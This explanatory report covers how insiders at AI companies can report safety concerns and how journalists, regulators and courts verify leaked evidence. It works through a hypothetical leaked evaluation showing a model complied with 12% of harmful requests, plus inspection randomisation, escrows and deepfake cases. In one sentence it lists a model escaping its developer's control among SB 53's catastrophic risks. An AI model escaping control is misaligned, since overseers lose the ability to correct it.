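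California's attorney general runs a hotline and refers callers to the appropriate agency, but the Institute for Law & AI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law, and that no federal agency has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. Staffing can also limit how many questions an agency asks. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year, and Beri and Baker cite an estimate of 30 to 50 staff to sort them. Even 50 people would each have to handle about 500 tips a year, or two every working day.

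### When the employer may be watching

Every online channel relies on a device that the source can trust. If an employer's software records a laptop's screen, encrypting the message does not help. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose meeting in person instead. They were looking for ways countries could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement, even if a government tried to suppress whistleblowers.

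Under one proposal, each company would regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the inspectors had secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the company could not tell who had reported something. The employees could also read the company's official declarations about their work. Representatives of both sides would supervise the computer the employees used but could not see its screen. If the company had declared that its model complied with 2% of harmful requests, a member of the evaluation team could tell the inspectors that the team's figure was 12%, without smuggling out a document.

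The inspectors would know whom they were talking to and could ask questions within limits agreed in advance, but they would need another way to obtain the original file. The company might also send impostors or leave out the people who knew most. Baker and colleagues suggest checking visitors' publication records and whether they know what their job requires. They concede that a company might still confine a secret to a few loyal people. Visits also depend on the company's cooperation, and sending everyone would be impractical at suppliers such as the chipmaker TSMC, which has around 100,000 employees.

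| Channel | Who learns the source's name | Follow-up questions | The original file |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureDrop | Nobody, unless the source reveals it | Yes, if the source returns | Reaches the newsroom unchanged |
| Signal | Often the reporter | Yes, quickly | Survives if the source sends it as a file |
| Lawyer | The lawyer | Yes, through the lawyer | The lawyer can keep it |
| Internal hotline | Possibly the employer | Depends on the system | Stays on the company's servers |
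| EU AI Office tool | Nobody, unless the source reveals it | Yes, through the inbox | The office receives a copy |
| US government offices | Often the officials handling the report | Yes, if the source leaves a way to reply | The office may receive a copy |
| In-person visit | The inspectors | Yes, face to face | Stays with the company |

### How often sources stay anonymous

Beri and Baker's March 2026 study examined 30 whistleblower cases drawn at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. Only four (13 percent) sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it: Reality Winner, and Chelsea Manning, who gave US military files to WikiLeaks.

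The 13 percent figure is probably too low for whistleblowers in general, as Beri and Baker note, because a named person makes a better news story and is more likely to end up on a list of famous cases. The sample is also small. Even if the lists were representative, four cases out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate between about 4 and 31 percent.

The retaliation figure is a range, 57 to 67 percent, because the evidence was unclear in three cases. Employers unjustly dismissed 20 to 30 percent of the whistleblowers, and at least four people received death threats. The bias towards famous successes could distort these figures in either direction. A dramatic dismissal helps make a case famous, but someone whose employer silenced them early would not be on the lists.

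Few sought anonymity, so most of the half who first reported inside their organisation had probably identified themselves to their employer before they went outside. An anonymous message to a regulator gives little protection to someone who has already raised the same complaint with a manager. But a named report creates a record that the employer knew about the complaint, and the employee may later need that record to prove retaliation.

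Proving it can be hard even with such a record. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of a senior OpenAI safety executive whom the company fired in January, within weeks of the executive's objections to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired the executive for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which the executive denies. Outsiders have almost no way to tell which account is right.

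### Whom the law protects

The main laws and the leading federal proposal differ in whom they cover and where those people may report.

| Law | People | Reports | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| California law, for legal violations | Any employee | Violations of law, including SB 53 | Government agencies, or someone in the company with authority over the employee or the problem |
| SB 53, for dangers | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken | The attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with similar authority |
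| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, shareholders, managers and others | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer or the authorities, and the public under certain conditions |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a US bill) | Current and former AI employees | Violations of law, or failures to respond to substantial dangers | Congress, the Justice Department or a superior, among others |

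Whether SB 53 would protect someone who reported the 12% result depends on where the company's 5% limit came from. If the limit was part of the safety framework that SB 53 requires the company to publish, releasing the model probably broke the law, and SB 53 would protect any employee who had reasonable cause to believe this and told the attorney general. If the limit was only an internal rule, the employee might have to rely on the law's protection for reporting dangers, which covers fewer employees. That protection probably covers a member of the evaluation team, but perhaps not an engineer who happened to receive the email.

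The danger must also meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, which is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only certain causes, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The Institute for Law & AI contrasts this with New York's general whistleblower law, which covers significant harm to even one person.

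In California, outside evaluators have weaker protection than employees of the companies whose models they test. Early drafts of SB 53 included contractors, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, but the final text refers only to employees. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* suggests that a good lawyer could argue for including some contractors. The law also doesn't list journalists among the people to whom an employee may safely report.

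An employer that retaliates faces a state fine of up to $10,000, which is 0.002 percent of the $500 million annual revenue threshold for a "large" developer under SB 53. A lawsuit is a more serious threat, because the employee can seek damages and a court order, and SB 53 shifts part of the burden of proof to the employer. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), California was still implementing the law in November 2026.

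The EU opened its AI whistleblower tool before it could offer users legal protection against retaliation. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning that this protection would begin only on 2 August 2026, when the Whistleblower Directive would start to cover reports about the AI Act. The directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true. It covers disclosures to the press only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. An employee in San Francisco can write to the AI Office, but would probably have to rely on American law if dismissed.

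American federal law protects private-sector workers mainly when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, which do not include many AI dangers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to fill this gap. It would let workers complain to the Department of Labor and then sue, and they could win back their jobs with double back pay. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* still listed the bill as in committee in June 2026.

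That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time including contractors. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. The protections were still proposals in August. Congress usually finishes the defence bill around the end of the year, so an insider would need to check whether the final text kept the protections. On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three broader AI bills before Congress. None was law yet, and none would override stronger state laws.

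### May the source keep copies?

Copying documents to support a lawful report is not always lawful. The EU directive addresses this most clearly, shielding people from liability for obtaining the information they report unless they committed a separate crime, such as hacking, to get it. Its preamble applies this protection to people who copy documents they were allowed to open, or take them off the premises, even if their contract forbids it.

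American law is less settled. SB 53 protects the disclosure of information but gives no express right to copy files. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a 2016 federal law, gives people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists or disclosures about dangers that break no law, and it may not cover the copying that came before the disclosure. American courts have often considered how an employee obtained the documents, whether they were relevant and who saw them, so a source who took three pages is in a better position than one who took a whole drive.

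An insider who decides not to copy the evaluation report can still write down its title, date, authors and location. A regulator with the power to demand documents could then ask for that specific report. But the company might delete or change it first, leaving the insider with only a recollection of it.

### When an inspection exposes the source

Even if a channel keeps the source's name secret, the recipient's next step may reveal it. If only six people opened the evaluation report and inspectors arrive a week later, the company can guess that one of the six prompted the visit. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, propose choosing whom to inspect partly at random, so that any inspection might have happened without a disclosure.

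A number called δ (delta) measures the source's exposure. If two worlds are identical except that an employee files one report in only one of them, the probability of any pattern of inspections may differ between them by at most δ. If δ is 0.1, a pattern that has a 30 percent chance without the report can have at most a 40 percent chance with it.

Suppose the company starts out thinking it equally likely that the employee did or did not file a report. A blind guess would be right 50 percent of the time. Richter and Kusner proved that watching the inspections can improve the company's chance of guessing correctly by no more than:

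δ × the smaller of the two starting probabilities

With δ = 0.1, this is 0.1 × 50 percent, so the company would be right at most 55 percent of the time. If it had initially put the chance of a report at only 10 percent, it would be right 90 percent of the time by assuming there was no report, and watching would add at most one percentage point.

These limits are averages, so a bad scheme could meet the 55 percent limit by exposing one reporter in ten with certainty and revealing nothing about the other nine. Protection therefore depends on how the inspector adds randomness as well as on the value of δ.

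In the simplest method, the inspector sometimes picks a company at random and otherwise inspects the one with the most reports. Suppose there are ten companies and no reports, so each has a 10 percent chance of inspection. Then an employee reports one company, putting it in the lead. If δ is 0.1, that company's chance can rise by at most 10 percentage points, to 20 percent. But this method ignores the size of the lead. A company with 50 reports has the same 20 percent chance as a company with one, so the inspector will miss it at least four times in five.

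Richter and Kusner's method keeps a separate count of reports for each company, adds random noise to every count and inspects the company with the highest total. That company's count then starts again from zero. One report changes a count by one, which the noise easily hides, but a large lead still shows. For a single inspection with δ = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about four reports. Their formulas give these results when nine of the ten companies have no reports:

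| Reports about the tenth company | Chance of inspection with simple randomisation | Chance with the counting method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At most 20% | 14% |
| 5 | At most 20% | 43% |
| 10 | At most 20% | 81% |
| 20 | At most 20% | Over 99% |

The counting method also spreads the risk more evenly among reporters. With δ = 0.1, even a pattern of inspections that would occur one time in 1,000 without an employee's report can at most slightly more than double the odds that the employee filed it. But a lone whistleblower is unlikely to trigger an inspection, and many secrets at AI companies are known to only a few people. The method also gives every report the same weight, so one hoaxer who files 20 false reports could send inspectors to an innocent company.

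The guarantee depends on the inspector being honest and keeping the counts secret. It holds even if the company knows how the method works and knows about every other report. But it covers only one report at a time. If an employee files five reports under δ = 0.1, the company's maximum chance of guessing correctly rises from 55 to 75 percent. Richter and Kusner tested the method in simulations and had no data from real inspections.

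Random selection hides only why inspectors chose a company. If they arrive and immediately ask for the evaluation report, the company will suspect that someone told them about it and can search its access logs. Inspectors can make the tip less obvious by asking every company they visit for all its safety test results from the past year, which would include the 12% result without singling it out.

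## How do investigators corroborate an account when no single file settles it?

Investigators corroborate an account by looking for evidence that neither the source nor a forger could have arranged. The journalists behind the Panama Papers did this with 11.5 million documents from the Panamanian law firm Mossack Fonseca. Their source used the name John Doe, never met them and communicated only through encrypted channels, according to Press Gazette's *Panama Papers*. Malaysiakini reported that an editor at Süddeutsche Zeitung, the German newspaper that received the files, said he did not know exactly how the source had obtained them.

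The newspaper and its partners verified the files by comparing them with public registers, witness testimony and court rulings, according to Firstpost's *More data than you have ever seen*. The documents covered more than 214,000 offshore companies, and a forger would have had to match records kept by many other people. An AI company's safety tests leave far fewer traces in public records, so a reporter who receives the hypothetical evaluation report has to find out who else might have evidence of the 12% result.

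### A working procedure

The order of the checks matters because some can spoil others. A company that hears about the report too early can search its access logs for the source, and a witness who has already seen the report can no longer describe it from memory alone.

A reporter can begin by checking the source's identity and access. In *Selfhood in the Shadows*, Trapp describes prototype tools that a Harvard group built with Psst, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the technology industry. One tool generates a random shopping list, which the source emails from a work account to a private one. The email's DKIM signature shows that the source controls a company account, while the company's logs show only a shopping list. Another tool proves that LinkedIn has verified the person's work email address. It also works for former employees who verified the address before leaving. The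 reporter still has to ask about the source's job and how the report arrived.

The reporter should then obtain the original file, if the source can safely supply it. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2022), from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), is a guide to investigating abuses with online material, but its advice on handling evidence also suits leaks. Prosecutors typically have to establish an item's authenticity and chain of custody, and OHCHR warns that unsound collection or preservation can make it unreliable as evidence. For the evaluation report, the reporter would save the email as a raw message, compute its hash on arrival, work only on copies and record everyone who handles it.

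Next, the reporter might ask about non-public details that someone else can check, such as what the team called its test, who objected to the release, or what happened at the meeting after the email went out. A chatbot can help a hoaxer invent fluent answers, so an answer has little value until the reporter has confirmed it. An honest engineer may not know who attended a meeting, so "I don't know" should count less against a source than a confident mistake.

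A hoaxer can arrange for friends to confirm a story, so the reporter also needs to find people the source did not suggest. The author lists of the company's published papers may include former members of the evaluation team. The reporter should ask them what the team found before the release without mentioning the 12% figure, because people who have heard a rumour or want to help may agree with it.

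Other records may contain traces of the test that a forger could not easily control.

| Record | What it could show | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider's bill | The company paid for computing on the dates of the test | It contains no test results, and other work may account for the cost |
| Outside evaluator's copy | What the report contained when the evaluator received it | The evaluator may have received a different version |
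| Colleagues' calendar entries | The team met to discuss the test before the release | The meeting may have had another purpose, and employees can edit their own entries |
| The released model's behaviour | How often the model complies with similar requests | Engineers may have added safeguards after the test |

A reporter usually needs another insider's help to see a bill or a calendar, but anyone with access to the released model can test it. According to the report, the model will comply with about 12 percent of similar requests if engineers added no safeguards. Suppose a researcher sends 100 requests and the model complies with ten. That result would occur about 11 percent of the time if the true rate were 12 percent, but only about 0.003 percent of the time if it were 2 percent, a likelihood ratio of about 3,750.

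The real ratio would be much lower, because the researcher's requests would differ from the team's. A hoaxer could also test the public model and then write a report to match, but a timestamp from before the release would rule that out.

The reporter puts the claims to the company last, without sending wording that might identify the source. A specific reply is more useful than a general denial because the reporter can check it. If the company says a second test gave 2% after engineers added safeguards, the reporter can ask when that test was run and go back to the former team members.

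### Combining several sources

Bayes' rule extends to several pieces of evidence by multiplying their likelihood ratios, provided that the pieces are independent:

odds after the checks = odds before × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3

Suppose the reporter starts with a 20 percent probability that the claim is true, or odds of 0.25. Three former employees each confirm it, and each confirmation is five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 0.25 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 31.25, a probability of about 97 percent. But if all three are repeating what one colleague told them, the reporter has only one confirmation, and the odds are 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, a probability of about 56 percent.

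| Independent confirmations, each with a ratio of 5 | Starting from 20% | Starting from 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 9% |
| 2 | 86% | 34% |
| 3 | 97% | 72% |

The calculation should also include failed checks. Suppose a suitable witness would confirm a true claim half the time and a false one 10 percent of the time. A confirmation then has the ratio of 5, and a failure to confirm has a ratio of 50 to 90, or about 0.56. Two confirmations and one failure raise the probability from 20 to 78 percent. A reporter who left out the failure would get 86 percent.

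Even a small chance that witnesses share a hidden source greatly weakens their combined testimony. With the same figures, three independent witnesses would all confirm a true claim 12.5 percent of the time and a false one 0.1 percent of the time. If there is a 1 percent chance that a hoaxer behind a false claim has coached all three, they would all confirm it about 1.1 percent of the time. The combined ratio then falls from 125 to about 11, and the final probability falls from 97 to 74 percent.

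### Are the sources really independent?

A reporter can test whether accounts are independent by asking each person how and when they learned of the result, then tracing every account back to someone who saw something directly. Several newsrooms received the food-delivery hoaxer's 18-page paper, but all the copies came from him, so they counted as one source.

Two witnesses can be independent sources on one question but not on another. If three members of the evaluation team separately remember reading the 12% figure, their accounts are good evidence that the leaked report is authentic. They are much weaker evidence that the model really complied with 12% of the requests, because a fault in the grading software would have misled all three. An engineer who ran the test again with different software would provide better evidence of the model's compliance rate.

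Shared wording across witness statements is a warning sign. Human Rights Watch's *Bangladesh Fair Trial Concerns at Tribunal* (2026) found that prosecutors and judges at Bangladesh's International Crimes Tribunal were relying on witness statements with duplicated passages. Investigating officers had recorded the statements, so the repetition may have come from them rather than the witnesses. Either way, a court cannot safely count such statements as separate accounts.

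Shared mistakes are more revealing than shared facts, because honest witnesses should agree about what happened but have little reason to make the same unusual error. If two former employees both place a meeting in a building that had closed a month earlier, one may have copied the other, or both may have read the same false document.

### The recording attributed to Sheikh Hasina

In March 2025 someone leaked a recording of a phone call in which a woman said she had authorised Bangladesh's security forces to "use lethal weapons" against protesters and shoot them wherever they found them. The voice appeared to be that of Sheikh Hasina, prime minister until protesters forced her from power in August 2024. UN investigators estimated that up to 1,400 people died in the unrest. The BBC's *Ex-Bangladesh leader authorised deadly crackdown, leaked audio suggests*, published in July 2025, describes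 how the broadcaster checked the recording.

The BBC reported that a government monitoring centre had recorded the call, and a source with knowledge of the recording dated it to 18 July 2024. It was unclear who had leaked the recording. Bangladesh's police compared the voice with known recordings of Hasina and found a match. The BBC then asked Earshot, a group of audio forensics experts, to examine it separately.

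Earshot heard frequencies typical of a telephone, along with background sounds, and concluded that someone had probably played the call through a speaker in a room and recorded it again. The analysts also found a faint hum from mains electricity throughout. The frequency of this hum drifts slightly over time, so a cut or an inserted passage can leave a jump in it. The noise floor, the level of background sound beneath the speech, was consistent too, and a passage from a different recording would often have changed it. Earshot also studied the speaker's rhythm, intonation and breathing. It found no evidence of editing and thought it highly unlikely that software had generated the speech.

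The second recording limits what these tests can prove. If a forger had edited the call and then played it through a speaker, the recorder in the room could still have picked up an unbroken hum. Playing a clip aloud can also blur the small flaws that reveal synthetic speech. The voice match helps rule out another woman's voice, but a good clone of Hasina's might also match.

The BBC also had police documents that fitted the recording. They showed that officers across Dhaka used military-grade rifles in the days after the call, but did not establish who had given the order. Two weeks after the BBC's report, Al Jazeera's *‘Shoot them’* (2025) described a call of the same date with the same key phrases. Its own experts had checked the recordings for AI manipulation and identified the callers by their voices. Because the analyses were separate, a mistake by any one laboratory mattered less. But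 all the copies may have come from the monitoring centre's file, and if someone had tampered with that file before it was copied, all the analysts could have missed it.

Hasina's party, the Awami League, said it could not confirm that the recording was authentic. It soon called the report "false and distorted", according to IANS's *Awami League expresses concern over 'false and distorted' media report*. In *How the BBC lied to readers about controversial prosecutors*, the party objected that Earshot had written "highly unlikely" instead of "impossible". That objection is weak because no acoustic test can show that forgery is impossible. The party's complaint that the BBC cited the police is stronger, because the police worked for the state prosecuting Hasina, but the BBC had not relied on them alone.

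The tribunal convicted Hasina of crimes against humanity in November 2025. Its verdict cited the police laboratory's finding that the recorded conversations were genuine and not AI-generated, according to Prothom Alo's *Sheikh Hasina ordered use of drones, helicopter, lethal weapons to kill*. An expert who identified Hasina's voice on four recordings also belonged to the prosecution and investigation team, according to The Financial Express' *‘Hasina ordered firing from helicopter’*. In a related case, the tribunal refused a defence request for foreign experts to test another call, according to The Business Standard's *ICT rejects Anisul-Salman's plea to test call recordings by foreign experts*. The court's acceptance of the recordings therefore supports Earshot's analysis less than another independent test would have.

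People can also dispute what a genuine recording means. The prosecution argued that in a different call, on 14 July, Hasina had ordered killings. A commentator in Prothom Alo's *Sheikh Hasina trial* disputed this reading and complained that the court-appointed defence lawyer had not asked basic questions about key evidence.

### Keeping reports sealed until they match

Once witnesses have compared their stories, an investigator can no longer make their accounts independent. An allegation escrow collects reports before the witnesses know about one another. Each witness gives a sealed report to a trusted agent, who forwards it only after receiving a set number of reports about the same person. Nobody has to make the first accusation alone, and nobody can copy an earlier report unless the accusers collude. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes this mainly for sexual harassment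 but also discusses corporate whistleblowing.

Many reports never match another one. Ayres and Unkovic simulated a university where each professor who harassed anyone harassed between one and four students. They based their assumptions about victims' behavior on informal conversations with professors and students. When two matching reports were enough to unseal them, the escrow raised the chance that a harasser would face an investigation from 27.3 to 31.2 percent, but about 74 percent of the sealed reports stayed sealed. When three were necessary, 97.1 percent stayed sealed. If most victims would otherwise have complained openly, the escrow slightly reduced investigations because some of them sealed their reports instead.

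A single agent might open reports early or give in to pressure from a powerful employer. In *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows*, Arun, Kate and colleagues (2018) designed a system that uses secret sharing to divide the agent's role among several organisations. Suppose the key to a report is the number 7. The source's computer picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each of three organisations one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height, so an organisation needs a second point to determine the line and find the 7.

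In this system, each source sets the minimum number of matching reports, including their own, that must be released together. If three people file matching reports and require two, three and five, all three reports stay sealed. If a fourth person files one and requires three, the system releases the reports requiring two, three and three. Arun and colleagues suggest that someone accusing an employer might want to require 50 or more. Only 40 people opened the hypothetical evaluation report, so an accusation about it with that requirement would probably never be released.

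Callisto, a nonprofit, runs an escrow for survivors of sexual assault and harassment at American colleges. Users identify the perpetrator by an email address, phone number or social media account. Callisto says a legal counsellor reviews each match before contacting the survivors individually. It reports that 15 percent of the entries in a two-year pilot produced a match.

Psst offers a similar service to technology workers, who can ask its lawyers to contact them only if someone else raises a related concern. *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025) reported that Psst's staff were matching the deposits themselves while the organisation developed software to do it. The Harvard group's prototype splits encrypted reports among independent servers and releases them when enough have the same company and issue labels. Applied Social Media Lab's *Identity Verification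 and Collective Safety with Psst* gives "AI safety" as a possible label. With a label that broad, a report about the 12% result could match one about poor security for model files, although neither supports the other.

### One person posing as several

An escrow can also produce a false match if one person files several reports. *Cryptography for #MeToo* (Kuykendall, Krawczyk and Rabin, 2019) identifies this weakness in the design published in *Callisto* (Rajan, Qin and colleagues, 2018). Users had to log in, but the system did not tie each accusation to the account holder's identity, so a malicious user could submit accusations under invented names until the system opened everyone's reports.

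An accused person could use the same trick to find out whether anyone has complained. Suppose an escrow opens after three accusations, and Bob files two against himself under false names. If the escrow contacts his false identities about a match, he learns that someone else has accused him.

Arun and colleagues make filing false reports riskier by requiring users to register under their real names in advance. The system hides the names until it releases a group of matching reports, then gives them to a designated authority. But Bob could still ask two registered friends to file the false reports. Kuykendall and colleagues accept that cryptography cannot prevent this and rely on the friends' fear of punishment. Registration also creates a list of potential whistleblowers. Arun and colleagues suggest that a company could ask all employees to register when they join, so that registering would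 not make anyone look suspicious.

Tools that prove employment without revealing a name do not show whether two reports come from different people. An employee might prove control of a work account once with the shopping list and again through LinkedIn, then file two reports as if from two colleagues. If each report has a likelihood ratio of 5, matching reports from two independent employees raise a 20 percent probability that the claim is true to 86 percent. If one person wrote both, the probability should rise only to 56 percent.

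Trapp expects lawyers and journalists to catch outsiders who pose as insiders, and they could use similar checks to find out whether two sources are the same person. A lawyer could ask each source about their own work and request a document that the other would be unlikely to have. Two lawyers could also call the two sources at the same time, though a hoaxer with an accomplice might still pass.

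## What can regulators and courts establish that the press cannot?

Regulators and courts can often order people to help corroborate a leaked report, whereas a reporter has to persuade them. An investigator with legal powers can treat the leaked copy as a lead and demand the original from the company's own systems, so the copy only has to be credible enough to justify the demand.

### From a leaked copy to the original

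Suppose an insider gives an American regulator a photograph of the first page of the hypothetical evaluation report. It has no signature, and the regulator can't tell whether someone changed a 2 to a 12. But the page shows a title, a date and the name of the test, so the regulator knows what to ask for.

The regulator would probably begin by telling the company to keep all records of its safety tests, since staff might otherwise delete them deliberately or in a routine clean-up. American companies must generally preserve relevant records once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If a company destroys electronic records to keep them from its opponent, a federal judge can tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to the company. Destroying or falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years in prison.

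Next, the regulator would demand the original file, its earlier versions, the email used to send it and the model's raw test answers. A company that wanted to hide the 12% figure would have to alter all of these consistently, along with the copies in a few dozen mailboxes. If the team had also sent the report to an outside contractor, the regulator could demand the contractor's copy from the contractor.

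Investigators can also question the evaluation team under oath, one person at a time. Someone who would ignore a reporter's call usually has to answer a subpoena, although witnesses can refuse to incriminate themselves. A witness who lies risks a perjury charge and cannot be sure that colleagues will tell the same lie.

If the company's own copy has the 12% figure, lawyers can use that copy in court instead of the photograph. Nobody then has to explain who took the photograph, which helps protect the source.

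All these powers need a legal basis. A plaintiff in a federal civil case must usually state a plausible claim before demanding documents, and police need probable cause for a search warrant. A leaked report can help meet either requirement. But if the company has broken no law and injured nobody who can sue, there may be no case in which to demand evidence.

### What a denial is worth

Compulsory powers also make a company's denial more informative. Lying to a reporter is not normally a crime, so a company may deny a genuine report as readily as a forgery, but giving a false answer to a subpoena is much riskier.

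Suppose a company always denies having a report that does not exist, and sometimes denies having a genuine one. The likelihood ratio of a denial is then the chance that the company would deny having a genuine report. The table shows how likely the report is to be genuine after a denial.

| Chance that the company would hide a genuine report | Starting from 20% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11% | 67% |
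| 10% | 2% | 29% |
| 1% | Under 1% | 4% |

If other evidence makes the report 80 percent likely to be genuine, and the company would deny a genuine report half the time, the report is still more likely genuine than not after a denial. An investigator therefore has good reason to keep going, for instance by questioning the evaluation team. Penalties for lying are useful even when they are never imposed, because they make companies less likely to conceal the truth.

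### Powers over AI developers in the EU

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission powers over companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these powers with fines.

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents that the Act requires these companies to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether they are complying. Providers of the most capable models must test them for serious risks, so the Commission could probably request the evaluation report. A company that withholds information, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

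Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough, or if it is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model and its source code through an API or other technical means. The experts could therefore repeat the test that gave the team's 12% figure to check whether it was right. They could also ask for the version from before engineers added safeguards, which reporters cannot reach through the public product.

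Neither article lets officials search a company's offices or question its employees under oath. EU competition investigators can inspect business premises without warning, but the AI Office largely depends on the company to find and hand over the right file. It is debatable how far the powers cover models that a company uses only internally, because the main duties apply to models on the EU market. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on that market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

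Officials must also protect trade secrets and other confidential information, so the AI Office might establish that a leaked report is genuine but be unable to tell the newspaper that published it.

### Powers over AI developers in the United States

No federal law gives an American agency comparable powers specifically over AI models. The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents when it suspects a company of deceiving consumers, and congressional committees can subpoena records and witnesses. Three states have passed laws on the largest developers, though only California's was in force in early December 2026. The details of the Illinois law come from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

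| Law | Status in early December 2026 | What it adds | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, and incident reports within 15 days | No audits or routine inspections |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, and incident reports within 72 hours | No duty to report every failed test |
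| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits | Audits begin only in 2028 |

These laws can miss a result like the one in the evaluation report. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly, covering events such as a death caused by a loss of control over a model. Failing an internal test is not such an incident, so the company would not have to report the 12% result within 15 days. California's attorney general can subpoena documents and testimony under general state law, but would first need a reason to investigate this company and this test, such as a tip from an insider.

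SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If the test concerned such a risk, a dishonest public denial could cost the company up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.01 percent of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be 3 percent, or $300 million.

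When developers redact a document they have to publish, the law requires them to keep the redacted information for five years, which preserves useful evidence. But incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law, so a reporter cannot obtain them by asking the state.

### The low threshold in Rule 901

Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs authentication in American federal courts. Whoever offers an item must produce enough evidence "to support a finding that the item is what the proponent claims it is". The judge does not have to be personally convinced that the item is authentic.

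For the evaluation report, testimony from a team member who recognised it would normally be enough to authenticate it. If a company handed over a document from its own files, courts also often treat that as good evidence that the document is authentic. Under a related rule, a qualified person can certify in writing that a copy has the same hash as the original, so no witness is needed.

The report would still have to satisfy other rules of evidence. Courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that its contents are true. But a company's opponent can use what its employees wrote about their work as evidence against it, so the hearsay rule would probably not keep the report out. The company could still tell the jury that the grading software was faulty.

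The threshold for accepting a recording as evidence is low. In *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), a defendant said that a recorded phone call was a deepfake, but a federal court in Virginia accepted it after hearing from someone who knew the defendant's voice. In a memo to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts its proposals, objected that deepfakes can fool people who know the speaker.

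New York's highest court reached the opposite conclusion in February 2026. In *Matter of M.S.*, a family court case, it ruled four to three that nobody had properly authenticated videos that appeared to show child abuse. The room and furniture matched the real home, but the majority reasoned that a forger could have started with real pictures, and it noted the technical skills of a person who had held the videos. The dissenting judges feared that anyone could now allege a deepfake without evidence and force the other side to disprove it. The majority's reasoning would cause problems for insiders at AI companies, because many of them have the skills to make a convincing fake.

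### False evidence that reached court

Even prosecutors with compulsory powers can accept a fabrication. In a federal case in Texas, an informant gave the government false audiovisual evidence, and a grand jury indicted an innocent person. The government later had the case dismissed without giving a reason on the public docket. The details emerged in January 2026 in *United States v. Hernandez*, when a court sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice.

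Brinsa (2026) points out in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that nobody has established that the informant used generative AI. The public record contains no sign that a forensic examination exposed the fabrication. A grand jury normally hears only the prosecution's side, so nobody there had the job of challenging the evidence. The threat of punishment did not deter this informant, though it gave the case a public ending.

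In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, the plaintiffs submitted videos that supposedly showed a witness speaking. In 2025 Judge Victoria Kolakowski compared them with an authentic video of the same woman and found that the voice was monotone, the pauses were in odd places and the mouth did not match the words. The metadata of one video listed an iPhone 6 as the camera, but the plaintiffs' account of how they had made it required features found only on the iPhone 15 and later models. Kolakowski ruled that the videos were deepfakes and threw out the plaintiffs' entire case as a punishment.

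This was a poor forgery, and its makers could have edited the metadata. Even when a court can obtain a file, it may be unable to analyse it. Kolakowski remained suspicious of other items the plaintiffs had submitted but wrote that the court lacked the time, money and technical expertise to examine them.

Courts can also order people to hand over a phone or computer. Lars Daniel, a digital forensics examiner whose article Capra's memo reproduces, considers examining the device the most reliable way to authenticate a disputed image. A genuine photograph sits among thousands of others on the phone, with consistent file names, times and system records. A forged text message may appear in a screenshot but not in the phone's message database or backups. The method can fail if someone uses the phone to photograph a fake on another screen. It is also intrusive, because an insider who photographed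 the evaluation report would have to surrender a device that might contain private messages and the names of other sources.

### What draft Rule 901(c) would change

The advisory committee has been considering deepfakes since 2023 and has written a possible new rule, 901(c), but has not approved it. The draft has two steps:

1. The party challenging an item must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone fabricated all or part of it with generative AI.
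2. If the challenger succeeds, the party offering the item must convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. Otherwise the jury will not see it.

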